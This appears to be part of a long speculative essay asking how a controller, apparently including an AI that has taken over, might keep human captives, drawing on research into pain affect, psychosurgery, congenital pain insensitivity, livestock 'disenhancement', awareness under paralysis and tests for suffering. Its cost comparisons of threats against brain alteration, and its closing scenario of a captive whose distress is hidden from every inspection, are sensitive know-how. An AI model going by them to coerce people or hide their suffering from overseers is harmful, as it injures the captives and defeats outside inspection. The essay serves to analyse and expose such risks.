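In 1936 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz announced an operation that cut connections in the frontal lobes. Surgeons operated on the frontal lobes of thousands of psychiatric patients over the next two decades, according to *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders*. The American doctors Walter Freeman and James Watts, who called their version lobotomy, also used it on people with severe pain. Many of them said afterwards that they still had the pain but it no longer bothered them.

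Pain researchers explain this by dividing pain into two parts. The sensory part tells someone where the pain is, how strong it is, and whether it burns or stabs. The affective part is how much they mind it. *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (Shriver, 2009) reviews evidence that the two depend on different brain areas. Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, can leave people feeling pain without finding it unpleasant. A patient with damage to the sensory cortex had a vague unpleasant feeling but couldn't locate or describe it. Morphine can also make people mind a pain less while they still feel it.

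Surgeons have used this since the 1960s in cingulotomy, an operation that destroys a small amount of tissue in or under the anterior cingulate on both sides. *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain* describes one series of 22 patients. Of the 15 with cancer, 67% had meaningful relief after a month, but only 50% did after six months. Five of the other seven had relief after a year. *The cingulum bundle* points out that the early research on cingulotomy is weak because it often lacked formal tests after surgery and proper comparison groups.

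Lobotomy took away much more than distress. Many patients became apathetic and struggled to start or plan anything, and Freeman later admitted the operation could destroy creativity. Rosemary Kennedy, a sister of the future US president, had a lobotomy in 1941 at 23 and lost much of her ability to walk and speak.

Cingulotomy is far milder. *The cingulum*, a review of 420 patients, found changes in emotion in at least 6.9%, seizures in 3.1%, and slowed movement or thinking in 1.9%, though the slowing passed within a week. But lists of complications can miss subtler losses. In 1999 Ronald Cohen and colleagues tested pain patients a year after cingulotomy and found that they did less on their own initiative, though most of their other mental abilities were intact. A controller might welcome this because planning an escape takes initiative, but skilled work often does too.

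Some people stop minding pain after a stroke or other brain damage, a rare condition called pain asymbolia. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who could feel a painful stimulus but hardly reacted to it anywhere on their bodies. They also failed to react normally to threatening gestures and sometimes to spoken threats, and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. The philosopher Colin Klein argues that such people have lost a general concern for their own bodies, rather than just one component of pain. If he is right, a controller that induced this condition in captives couldn't frighten them into obedience, and they would also have little interest in avoiding injury.

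### Pain, fear and the amygdala

Experiments on mice have located some of the cells that make pain unpleasant. For *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (2018), Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues mounted tiny microscopes on mice's heads and watched cells in the amygdala. About a quarter of the active cells responded to painful heat, cold or pinpricks. The team then altered such cells so that a drug could silence them.

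The mice still pulled their paws away from painful things as readily after the cells were silenced, but they paid less attention to the paw afterwards and made less effort to escape. The team also put mice on a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Untreated mice soon learned to avoid both ends, while treated mice visited them more often and stayed longer.

The treatment didn't make the mice less anxious in a raised maze. If it worked the same way in people, captives might stop minding pain but still be as frightened as ever of other things. They would still suffer a lot, and the controller could still threaten them with the things they feared.

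Damage to the human amygdala has reduced both pain and fear. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* discusses H.M., a man whose surgeons removed both amygdalas and nearby tissue to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, he didn't find even the hottest stimulus in a test painful, but he also couldn't form new lasting memories. Another patient, S.M., lost both amygdalas to a rare disease and felt almost no fear, even when a man held a knife to her throat. But she panicked when researchers had her breathe air rich in carbon dioxide in 2013, so someone who seems fearless may still be terrified by something nobody has tested.

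Surgeons have also deliberately damaged the amygdala to make people less violent. In the 1960s the Japanese surgeon Hirotaro Narabayashi reported that most of his patients became calmer. Courts have been wary of such surgery on detained people, as in the Kaimowitz ruling of 1973.

Newer research suggests that the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness aren't always easy to separate. In *A molecularly defined basalo-prefrontal-thalamic circuit regulates sensory and affective dimensions of pain*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied cells that connect the front of the brain to the thalamus, a relay for sensory signals. In male mice, these cells became less active during pain. Keeping them inactive made the mice more sensitive, and activating them relieved pain. Because this circuit influences both the sensation and its unpleasantness, a controller that used it to make pain less unpleasant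 might also dull the sensation that warns of injury.

### People born without pain

Some people have never felt ordinary pain. In one form of this condition, both copies of the SCN9A gene are faulty, so pain-sensing nerve cells lack a working channel that they need to send signals. These people can feel touch and usually have normal intelligence, but they have no sense of smell.

Cox, Sheynin and colleagues (2010), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, describe three sisters from an Israeli Bedouin family, aged 15, 5 and 3, whose injuries caused them little distress. They had burns, broken bones and missing toes, and had bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth. One had a broken shoulder that was noticed only because it swelled. Bone infections had deformed their limbs.

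A British girl with the same condition bit her fingers while teething. At four she broke a bone in her foot, and because she wasn't in pain, doctors mistook the break for a skin infection and took weeks to X-ray it. By age five she had stopped biting her fingers because people had taught her and reasoned with her.

The injuries accumulate, and *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* reports that they help to shorten the lives of affected children. *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs* reports similar injuries, burns and fractures, in two littermates that didn't react to painful stimuli.

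Even people born unable to feel pain may feel it later. *Case Report: Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman who had never felt pain until she gave birth. She then developed symptoms that she readily described as pain and that looked like the result of nerve damage. A controller that assumed its captives couldn't feel pain might ignore such complaints.

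Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, has had a much easier life. Doctors noticed her at 66, when she needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation that is normally very painful. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, traced her condition to two genetic changes. One was a common variant of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body makes. The other was a missing stretch of DNA in a neighbouring gene they named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects.

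Cameron often noticed a burn only when she smelled it. Her hip had badly deteriorated without hurting, and she said that eating Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. Habib and colleagues describe her as talkative and happy, but she often lost her keys or forgot words mid-sentence.

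Cameron is the best evidence that someone can live with very little pain or anxiety and still have a full, independent life. But she is only one person, and we can't tell how much of her cheerfulness comes from her genes. Her son inherited the missing stretch of DNA but not the common variant, and he is only partly insensitive to pain. Copying her condition with a drug has also been difficult, since drugs that block the FAAH enzyme have failed to relieve pain in trials.

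A controller might not want captives like Cameron, because few punishments would hurt them. It could still threaten to take away something they loved, but it would lose its most basic tool of coercion, physical pain.

### What a keeper would have to supply

Pain makes people pull away from danger, rest an injury, learn from it and ask for help. The mice in Corder's experiment still pulled away from danger but lost much of the other responses. The children with SCN9A mutations lacked nearly all of them, so their carers had to check for injuries and teach them rules.

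A captor keeping people who can't feel pain would need to do the same on a larger scale. It would have to inspect their skin, eyes and mouths, watch for limps and swelling, and scan for problems that don't show, such as an inflamed appendix. It would also have to control the temperature of everything they touched and make them stop using an injured limb. A machine could do most of this, but it would add to the cost. In the earlier invented cost table, direct control was only 1 unit a day cheaper than threats, so threats would be cheaper if the health checks cost more than that.

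The controller could instead give its captives an artificial warning. The surgeon Paul Brand tried this with leprosy patients, who injured themselves badly because the disease had destroyed the nerves in their hands and feet. His team fitted gloves and socks with sensors that set off a sound or a light when the pressure became dangerous. Patients often ignored the warnings when they wanted to finish what they were doing. The team then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that could still feel, but patients switched off the device when it got in their way.

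Brand concluded that a warning has to be unpleasant and out of the patient's control. A controller could easily put the switch that turns off the warning out of reach, but it would then be causing pain again. It might do better to prevent injuries directly, for example by locking a machine whenever a hand got too close. The captives would then be safe without learning anything, and would depend on the controller for protection that other people get from their own bodies.

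### Livestock that don't mind pain

Philosophers have argued about a version of this for farm animals. Adam Shriver, the ethicist who commented on Neiry's cows, proposed in 2009 that farmers replace animals in factory farms with ones that don't mind pain.

Shriver based this on two lines of genetically altered mice. The first lacked the enzymes AC1 and AC8. These mice reacted normally to brief pain, but when researchers injected an irritant into a paw, they licked that paw far less than usual over the next few hours. An injection into the cingulate that partly made up for the missing enzymes brought the licking back, which suggests that the lack of enzymes there had reduced it. The second line lacked the protein P311. These mice reacted normally to heat and pressure but didn't learn to avoid a place where they had received the irritant.

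The welfare argument is that factory farming causes enormous suffering, and not enough people will give up meat to end it soon. If farmers are going to keep these animals anyway, it would be better to keep ones that suffer less. Companies might agree to the change because they would only have to create the trait once and could then breed more animals with it. Shriver would prefer that people stopped eating factory-farmed meat altogether, so he claims only that keeping the altered animals would be better than keeping the present ones.

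He also raises several problems with his own proposal. Animals that don't learn to avoid harm may injure themselves more, so farmers would need to take extra precautions. If the change affects only pain, the animals could still be frightened or depressed. Farmers might also treat them more carelessly or cruelly because the animals seem not to mind. He endorses the philosopher Bernard Rollin's rule that altered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock, but a controller would have no particular reason to follow it.

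Many people dislike the idea even if it works. In discussion groups described in Faunalytics' *What The Public Thinks About Genome Editing In Farmed Animals*, people in several countries brought up, unprompted, animals that can't feel pain, and most rejected the idea. *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* (Murphy and Kabasenche, 2018) argues against it partly by comparing it to deliberately taking capacities away from humans.

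### The blind hens

The best-known test case is a strain of hens born blind. In large flocks, sighted hens often peck each other's feathers and sometimes kill and eat each other. Ali compared blind and sighted hens for two months in *The effect of ’rc’ mutation on the performance of chickens*. The blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs. A 1985 paper from the same research reported that the blind hens also ate less and had less damage to their feathers and combs.

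The philosopher Paul Thompson called the resulting puzzle the blind chicken problem. If blind hens suffer less in a crowded barn, anyone who cares only about how hens feel should prefer them to sighted ones. Yet most people find breeding blind hens repellent, and it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

One objection to breeding blind hens is that it violates a hen's nature, or telos. The veterinary scientist John Webster uses blind hens to argue that animals' feelings aren't all that matters. But Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues reply in *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (2014) that a strain of blind hens has a different nature, with different interests. Rollin, who did much to popularise the idea of telos, saw no moral problem in changing an animal's nature if it made the animal happier and harmed no one else.

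Later evidence also suggests that blind hens fare worse than first thought. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (2011) compared 20 blind chicks with 20 sighted ones. The blind chicks weighed less, walked in circles and pecked at the air. In a later experiment that Sandøe and colleagues describe, nearly 30% of one blind strain died in the first two weeks, compared with 4% of sighted chicks. Blind adults also spent less time with the flock and bumped into objects and other birds. Sandøe and colleagues think that the sighted hens in the original study may have been doing so badly that the blind ones looked well off by comparison.

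Judging a change only by the problem it is meant to solve can miss the harm it does. The blind hens stopped pecking each other, but they probably still wanted company, and they had lost the sense that helped them find it.

Critics' main reply to both proposals is that farmers should improve the animals' surroundings instead of altering the animals. Monsó and Hintze, in *For their own good?*, accept that animals without bad feelings would be better off than those now in factory farms, but they think ordinary animals in better surroundings could have a much better life still. Shriver and McConnachie (2018), in *Genetically Modifying Livestock for Improved Welfare*, also call the existence of alternatives the strongest argument against the idea. Sandøe and colleagues add that even someone who cares only about welfare could oppose altering animals if doing so got in the way of a better solution.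 But this objection requires the better solution to be likely, not just possible. Hiekel and Ach (2025), in *Genome Editing for Farm Animal Welfare in a Non-Ideal World*, note that after years of criticism, nobody has worked out how to make livestock farming kinder on a global scale.

Improving conditions seems clearly best if the keeper is willing to do it. For human captives, the obvious improvement is to let them go, and a controller that won't release them may not be willing to improve much else. The relevant comparison would then be between altered and unaltered captives in the same bad conditions, which is where Shriver's argument is strongest.

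### Breeding for tameness

Breeders can also make animals easier to manage without removing a sense. *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard* (Durham, 2009) describes a line of hens bred to be less aggressive. Fewer of them died, even with untrimmed beaks, and they laid as many eggs as commercial hens. These hens seem to offer most of the benefits expected from blind hens, with much less harm to the birds.

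An experiment of this kind began in Siberia in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, mostly from a fur farm. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who took over after his death, described the method in *American Scientist* in 1999. Once a pup was a month old, an experimenter regularly offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team scored the foxes only on friendliness, and usually bred no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would come mainly from their genes.

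By the sixth generation, some fox pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dog puppies. Such foxes made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the foxes the team was breeding by 1999.

The tame foxes also had lower levels of stress hormones in their blood. After 12 generations, their levels were slightly more than half those of ordinary farm foxes. After about 30 generations, the levels had halved again and rose less sharply under stress. So the tame foxes probably weren't just hiding their fear of people. But they still lived in cages, and they may have been bored or lonely even if they liked their keepers.

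The foxes changed quickly partly because of their history. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that Belyaev's foxes came from Canadian stock that people had farmed for decades, so some of the taming may have happened before the experiment began.

*Are we the Wolves now?*, a speculative forum post, describes an AI breeding humans to be agreeable and less prone to stress. The fox experiment suggests that this might work, but it would be slow in humans. Foxes can breed at about one year old, whereas if human generations lasted 25 years, ten would take 250 years and thirty would take 750.

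Belyaev's rule would also be very demanding to apply to people. If only one woman in five had children, each would need about ten to keep the population steady. A controller could select less strictly, but then each generation would change less. It could edit embryos or use artificial wombs to speed this up, provided it knew which genes to change. Tameness in foxes involves many genes, and obedience in people probably involves even more. The foxes also only came to like people, and the experiment didn't test whether they would work for them.

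### Altering people or replacing them

Surgery, unlike breeding, removes a capacity from someone who already has it. If a controller operates on a woman so that she no longer minds pain, she suffers less but loses that capacity. Breeding docile people doesn't help the original captives, who go on suffering until they die, and most of whom may be forbidden to have children.

It is harder to judge whether breeding harms the descendants. Sandøe and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Clare Palmer, explain that a hen bred to be blind hasn't lost her sight, because she never had any. If the breeder had chosen differently, a different hen would have existed. By the same reasoning, a person bred to be docile has no earlier, freer self to compare with, and can't say that the breeding made them worse off. The controller may still have created a worse world than it could have, or wronged the people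 it stopped from having children.

This also affects how to count any reduction in suffering. Contented descendants could suffer much less on average than the captives before them, even though the controller had not relieved anyone's suffering.

### Running on degrees of well-being

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce argues that humans should use genetic engineering to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He wants people to live on gradients of well-being, because if they were always equally blissful, they couldn't use their feelings to decide what to do. Touching a hot stove would feel much less wonderful than not touching it, but it would never feel bad.

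The reward-shift argument applies here too, because choices depend on differences between outcomes. But we don't know whether a living mind could learn that way, since no one has built one to test it.

The altered mice probably failed to avoid harm because painful places no longer felt any worse than others. Pearce's design would keep that difference, so the mice don't show whether it would work. Jo Cameron isn't a full test either. Her well-being seems to stay well above zero, but she barely notices a burn, so her injuries show what happens when harm doesn't lower well-being.

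A more serious problem is that the drop would be smaller. Suppose someone's feelings normally range from −10 to 10, and an engineer squeezes them into the range from 0 to 10. Every difference is then half as large. If feelings still vary randomly by as much as before, the person would need about four times as many tries to learn which of two options is better. That may not matter when choosing breakfast, but it would when learning which snakes to avoid. The engineer could compensate by reducing the randomness too, or by making the drop for serious dangers especially large.

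The drop would also have to get the captive's attention in time. Brand's patients ignored his warning sounds and lights when they were busy, though these are a poor substitute for a sudden loss of happiness. Reflexes could deal with some emergencies, since Corder's mice still pulled away from painful things with the cells silenced. A captive whose well-being fell from 8 to 2 might take good care of a broken leg, but we don't know if a fall from 8 to 7 would be enough.

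Monsó and Hintze doubt that an animal without bad feelings would do much, because boredom and discomfort often prompt animals to act. This is a stronger objection to constant contentment than to Pearce's proposal, since someone who feels good but could feel better still has a reason to act. But some behaviour may depend on feeling bad. Monsó and Hintze cite an experiment in which rats on an anti-anxiety drug were much less likely to free a trapped companion, though they still opened the same kind of container to get chocolate. Pearce could reply that rats might help because it feels good to see a companion free, which the experiment didn't test.

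If Pearce's design worked, it would protect captives from misery without making them docile. They would still want some things more than others, and they could still prefer freedom to captivity. A controller could also still threaten to make their days worse.

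## Suffering that compliant behaviour can hide

Jo Cameron can describe how she feels and has no obvious reason to lie, so her calm is probably real. Captives who look just as calm might be distressed, because some drugs stop people from showing distress without relieving it. The best evidence comes from surgery, where anaesthetists often paralyse patients and rely on other drugs to keep them unconscious.

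### Paralysed and awake

In the 1940s anaesthetists began using curare, a South American hunting poison, to relax patients' muscles. A large enough dose leaves someone completely still, but nobody was sure whether it also made them unconscious. Some doctors believed it did, and operated on paralysed patients with only a local anaesthetic or none at all.

The American anaesthetist Scott Smith tested this on 10 January 1946 by having colleagues paralyse him while he was fully awake. The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* gives a timeline of the experiment. The first injection began at 2.11 p.m. By 2.20 Smith could no longer speak, so he answered questions by nodding and twitching his fingers. At 2.26 he couldn't open his eyes, but he was still answering correctly and could still feel pain. His colleagues put a breathing tube into his windpipe at 2.45 and began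 reversing the drug six minutes later.

The team published the result in 1947 as *The lack of cerebral effects of d-tubocurarine*. Thirty years later, Smith told an interviewer that he had felt as if he was drowning, and had panicked so badly that he felt almost psychotic. His memory could have changed by then, but Pandit (2025) says in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* that the original report also describes choking and breathlessness.

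Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024) point out in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* that being awake and paralysed can be traumatic even without pain. Their team had paralysed ten anaesthesia professionals with two modern drugs. One drug made the body feel heavy, while the other felt like lying comfortably at rest. Anxiety was still common, even though the volunteers had agreed to the experiment and knew exactly what was happening to them. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* quotes one who said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die."

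Like heavy sedation, paralysis would suit only a controller that wanted to store people, move them or operate on them.

### Counting the patients who were awake

The number of patients researchers find to have been awake during surgery depends on how they look for them. NAP5, a large audit of hospitals in the UK and Ireland published in 2014, counted patients who came forward with a memory of being awake. That gave a rate of about 1 in 19,600 general anaesthetics, according to *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness*. Studies that interview patients after surgery usually find about 1 in 1,000.

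A third method doesn't depend on memory. In the isolated forearm technique, an anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before giving the paralytic, so the drug doesn't reach that hand. The patient can then squeeze someone's fingers when asked, even though the rest of the body can't move.

Lennertz and colleagues tried this with 338 people aged 18 to 40, shortly after an anaesthetist had inserted a breathing tube (*Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, 2023). Thirty-seven of them, or 11%, responded to commands. Medical Brief reported that about half of the 37 signalled that they were in pain. None of them remembered the commands afterwards, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022).

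NAP5's rate for patients who received a paralytic was 1 in 8,000, so the rate in the forearm test was nearly 900 times as high. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Lennertz's team tested young people at an especially risky moment. But other forearm studies have found even higher rates. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a pooled analysis of 1,131 patients in which 35% responded at some point.

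It isn't clear what these patients experience. Pandit points out that they rarely move the free hand unless told to, whereas someone trying to raise the alarm might move it unprompted. In Lennertz's study, 13 people responded to a command but not to a nonsense sentence, while four responded only to the nonsense sentence, which is weak evidence that the patients understood the words. Still, many of them could apparently report pain when they would have looked peaceful to an observer.

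Anaesthetists can't rely on other bodily signs either. In the NAP5 report, the chapter *Neuromuscular blocking drugs* by Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo cites a review of 271 cases of awareness. Only 20% of these patients had a racing pulse, 18% had high blood pressure and 14% moved.

Paralysis that hides distress may also increase it. In NAP5, 59 patients reported paralysis without pain and 26 reported pain without paralysis, and 61% of those who felt paralysed were distressed. Pandit suggests that the brain becomes more aroused when it sends a command to move and gets no feedback that the movement has happened, but he admits that he fitted this theory to the findings afterwards. Understanding the paralysis seems to help. One patient who felt pain during surgery wasn't very worried about being unable to move, because they knew that surgical patients were supposed to be paralysed.

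### The paralytic in lethal injection

Many American states have executed prisoners with three drugs in a row: an anaesthetic, a paralytic, and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), two Kentucky prisoners challenged this method in the US Supreme Court. Kentucky argued that the paralytic prevented involuntary movements that witnesses might mistake for distress, and hastened death. The prisoners argued that if the anaesthetic failed, the paralytic would hide real distress.

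Both sides accepted that without a proper dose of anaesthetic, the other two drugs would create an unacceptable risk of suffocation and pain. They disagreed about how likely an improper dose was. The Court ruled for Kentucky because the prisoners hadn't shown that the risk was large enough. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but noted that Kentucky had banned putting down animals with the kind of paralytic drug it used in executions.

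The best-known evidence of failure is disputed. In 2005 Leonidas Koniaris and colleagues tested blood taken from 49 prisoners after execution, and found less anaesthetic than surgery would require in 43 of them. Critics replied that levels of the drug in the blood change after death, so the samples couldn't show how much had been there during the execution. The dispute is hard to resolve largely because the paralytic hides signs of suffering that witnesses could otherwise report. Texas and some other states have since switched to a single large dose of a barbiturate, with no paralytic.

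### Restless but obedient

A drug can also leave someone able to move and work while making them miserable. Akathisia is a tormenting inner restlessness, often with an urge to pace or rock from foot to foot. Antipsychotics are the usual cause. Between 14% and 35% of patients on them have it, according to *Drug Efficacy in the Treatment of Antipsychotic-Induced Akathisia*, which also links it to a higher risk of suicide. *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* gives a wider range of estimates, from 8% to 76%.

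The movements and the feeling can occur separately. Some patients pace without feeling restless. *"Phantom akathisia" in an amputated leg of a sarcoma patient* describes a woman who felt the restlessness in a leg she no longer had. It went away when she stopped taking the drug that caused it, so the feeling came from her brain and could occur without a limb to show it.

The case most relevant to a controller is described in *Haloperidol in Normals*, a 1977 letter by two psychiatrists, Belmaker and Wald. In preparation for a study, each received 5 milligrams of haloperidol, an antipsychotic, injected over two minutes. Within ten minutes their thinking and movements slowed and they felt profoundly restless. They were severely anxious but not sleepy, and both stayed off work for more than 36 hours.

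Both also reported a "paralysis of volition". They felt unable to read, make a phone call or do housework of their own accord. They could do these things if someone demanded it, so they would have seemed slow but obedient to anyone giving them orders.

Only two people took the drug, and they knew what they were taking and had no placebo to compare it with. A controller also couldn't count on the effect, since most patients on antipsychotics don't develop akathisia and many of those who do are visibly agitated. But their experience shows that one drug can reduce initiative and cause severe distress while preserving obedience. This is also a concern with chemical restraint in nursing homes, because a resident with advanced dementia may be unable to explain what the drug feels like, and staff may mistake akathisia for ordinary agitation and give more of the drug that caused it.

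### Suffering that nobody remembers

Some drugs stop people from forming memories but leave them awake. In the early twentieth century, doctors gave women in labour a mixture of morphine and scopolamine called twilight sleep. Many screamed and thrashed, and staff sometimes tied them to padded beds. Afterwards the women remembered little, and some were delighted because they believed the birth had been painless.

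Modern anaesthetists also rely partly on patients forgetting. Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo write that anaesthetists have traditionally dealt with awareness in paralysed patients by giving enough of a sleep-inducing drug to prevent recall in most of them. By that standard, the drug has worked even if a patient wakes and later forgets it.

Forgetting does prevent harm. Some NAP5 patients had flashbacks or became terrified of future operations, which people who remember nothing may avoid. But forgetting doesn't undo the pain. If pain mattered only when someone remembered it, the pain of a person who died during an operation wouldn't matter.

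A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit suggests that most people don't really believe that forgetting makes pain unimportant. You wake up in hospital, unsure whether you had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Either way, the doctors make you forget the pain. Most people hope they had the ten hours yesterday, which suggests that we care less about pain once it is over. But they also dread the hour to come, even though they know they will forget it.

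Memory is an unreliable measure of pain even without drugs. In a 2003 study, Donald Redelmeier and colleagues prolonged about half of 682 colonoscopies by leaving the instrument almost still for up to three minutes at the end. This made the ending milder, and these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did.

Fear can also survive without a conscious memory. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described hiding a pin in his hand and pricking a woman who had severe amnesia. She later refused to shake his hand but couldn't explain why. A captive with no memory of a painful procedure might still panic at the door of the room where it happened.

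Erasing memories would usually undermine a threat, because captives learn from punishment. But it could help a controller that kept punishing the wrong people. In the earlier example, the controller mistakenly punished a quarter of obedient captives, so it had to threaten a punishment of 40. If it later discovered these mistakes and erased them from everyone's memory, captives would believe that obedience kept them safe, and threatening 20 would be enough. Obedient captives would still suffer 5 on average without knowing it, and the controller would have less reason to stop making mistakes.

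### Why a controller would treat the signs

A controller could hide suffering without intending to. Suppose it tries different changes to its captives' brains and keeps whatever reduces interruptions to their work. A change that makes captives content will pass this test, but so will one that only stops them from crying out. If the second is easier to make, the controller will tend to choose it.

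Surgeons and anaesthetists have faced a similar choice, even though they care about their patients. A surgeon needs the patient to stay still, and either more anaesthetic or more paralytic can achieve this. Pandit describes the Liverpool technique, an older and now discredited method that relied mostly on deep paralysis and used less of the drugs that cause unconsciousness. An indifferent controller would have no equivalent of NAP5's guidance, which is that when a patient moves, the anaesthetist should first deepen the anaesthesia or pain relief, and not just add more paralytic.

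Whether the controller does better by treating only the signs of distress depends on what other losses the distress causes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a captive's distress loses the controller 5 a day through interruptions and 1 a day through careless work. Suppressing the signs costs 1 a day and ends the interruptions but not the careless work, for a total of 2. Removing the distress costs 3 a day and ends both losses, so suppressing the signs is cheaper by 1.

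If the work is delicate and carelessness costs 4 a day, suppressing the signs of distress costs 5 in total, so removing the distress is cheaper. The two options cost the same when carelessness costs 2 a day.

Removing the suffering could also be cheaper in several other situations:

- The cause is easy to fix, like the shower spray that upset one nursing home resident.
- The distress shows itself in many ways, so the controller would need a separate fix for each one.
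- Stress damages the health of captives it wants to keep for decades.
- Suppressing the signs also suppresses the work, as paralysis would.

Surgery on premature babies is an example of stress damaging health. Into the 1980s, doctors often operated on them with a paralytic and very little pain relief. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial of 16 premature babies who all received a paralytic and nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Half also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The babies without fentanyl had much larger rises in stress hormones and more complications after surgery. The trial showed that even someone who cared only about keeping the babies alive had a reason to give them the painkiller.

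### Tests for suffering and how they fail

Besides watching captives work, the obvious way for an outsider to find out whether they are suffering is to ask them. A person can report dread, boredom or despair that no instrument would detect, but threats, rewards, memory-erasing drugs and paralysis can all make the answer unreliable. So could a change that made someone approve of everything. Honest reports can also come late. Among NAP5 patients who hadn't received a paralytic, half waited more than three years to say anything, and one waited almost 40.

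Stress hormones don't depend on what someone is willing to say, and measuring them revealed a difference between the babies in Anand's study that nobody could have seen by watching. But these hormones also rise with excitement and can fall as the body adapts to long-term stress. Drugs can block them too. Etomidate, an anaesthetic, suppresses cortisol production for hours, so a captive on a similar drug could have low cortisol even while suffering.

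Brain scans can detect some kinds of pain. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues found a pattern of brain activity that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth more than 90% of the time. The pattern responded much less when people who had recently been through a break-up looked at a picture of their former partner. That makes it a better test of physical pain, but it could miss the suffering of a grieving or terrified captive. It might also wrongly indicate suffering in someone who still feels pain but no longer minds it, as some people do after brain surgery.

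Simpler brain monitors can fail completely. Anaesthetists use the BIS monitor to judge how deeply a patient is unconscious. It gives a score from 0 to 100, and awake people usually score in the 90s. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* reports that the median score of Schuller's paralysed volunteers fell to 66 on one drug and 73 on the other, although their raw brain waves hadn't changed. The scores fell because the device had partly been measuring muscle activity.

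Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025), in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, later played the same kind of recordings to another monitor. Its consciousness score fell below 60, the level that supposedly indicates anaesthesia, in 15 of 19 trials. A second score, meant to reflect responses to pain, fell below 60 in 11 of the trials.

Betley's team used place preference to test whether mice dislike artificial hunger. The test works without language, but it can't distinguish liking a place from craving something there. Warlow's rats would have seemed to prefer the rod that shocked them. Drugs that interfere with memory could also distort the result, because the animal has to learn which place is which. And if both places are equally bad, the animal may have no preference.

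A more specific test is whether animals choose painkillers. Danbury and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, trained meat chickens to distinguish two coloured feeds, one of which contained a painkiller. When the birds could choose, lame ones ate more of the drugged feed than healthy ones, and its share of their diet rose with the severity of their lameness. The drug also improved their walking.

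An earlier trial, *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, makes it less likely that the drug was just a stimulant. Lame birds took about 34 seconds to cross an obstacle course without the painkiller and 18 seconds with it, while healthy birds took about 11 seconds either way. Lameness was also common on farms at the time. *Self-selection of analgesic drugs by broiler chickens* cites a survey in which 26% of commercial birds were lame enough to harm their welfare, even though they were still gaining weight.

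But the painkiller has to work on the type of pain involved. *Self-administration of an analgesic does not alleviate pain in beak trimmed chickens* (2008) found no sign that birds with trimmed beaks ate more of the same drug than other birds did. The trimmed birds may not have been in pain, or they may have had nerve pain that this drug doesn't relieve. Captives who were frightened rather than hurt would have no reason to choose an ordinary painkiller. If the drug were addictive, captives might choose it without being in pain, and their choice could be mistaken for a sign of pain.

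### A captive who passes every test

Suppose a controller makes a captive woman sort parts at a workbench, but she keeps getting up to look for a way out. The controller gives her a drug that affects her as haloperidol affected Belmaker and Wald. She now sits and sorts when told, but feels severe anxiety all day.

Each remaining problem leads to another fix. Her restless legs shake the bench, so an implant blocks the movement. She is slow to start work in the morning, so an electrode makes her crave being at the bench without enjoying it. When she complains, work stops, so the controller switches off the electrode until she says she is fine. Long-term stress is damaging her health, so a drug keeps her cortisol normal.

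| Test | Result | Why she passes |
|---|---|---|
| Watching her | She sits still and works | The implant blocks the restless movements |
| Asking her | She says she is fine | Complaining costs her the current she craves |
| Stress hormones | Cortisol is normal | A drug controls it |
| Brain scan for pain | No sign of pain | She is anxious, but nothing hurts |
| Place preference | She chooses the bench over an empty room | She craves the current there |
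| Painkiller choice | She ignores the painkiller | It doesn't relieve anxiety |

The controller made all these changes to keep her working and healthy, not to deceive an inspector. But she is still distressed, and more tests of the same kind might not reveal it.

An inspector could do better by borrowing the idea behind the isolated forearm technique, which keeps one channel of communication free of interference. The inspector could stop the drugs and the current long enough for withdrawal to pass, ask the captive in private what her days had been like, and make sure the controller never learned her answer. This would work only if she could still remember those days and the inspector had enough power over the controller to insist on these steps.

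## Is a contented captive badly off?

Suppose the inspector does everything right, and the woman at the workbench says, this time truthfully, that her days have been good. She enjoys sorting parts, sleeps well and fears nothing. But she is still a captive, and many people would feel that something is badly wrong with her life.

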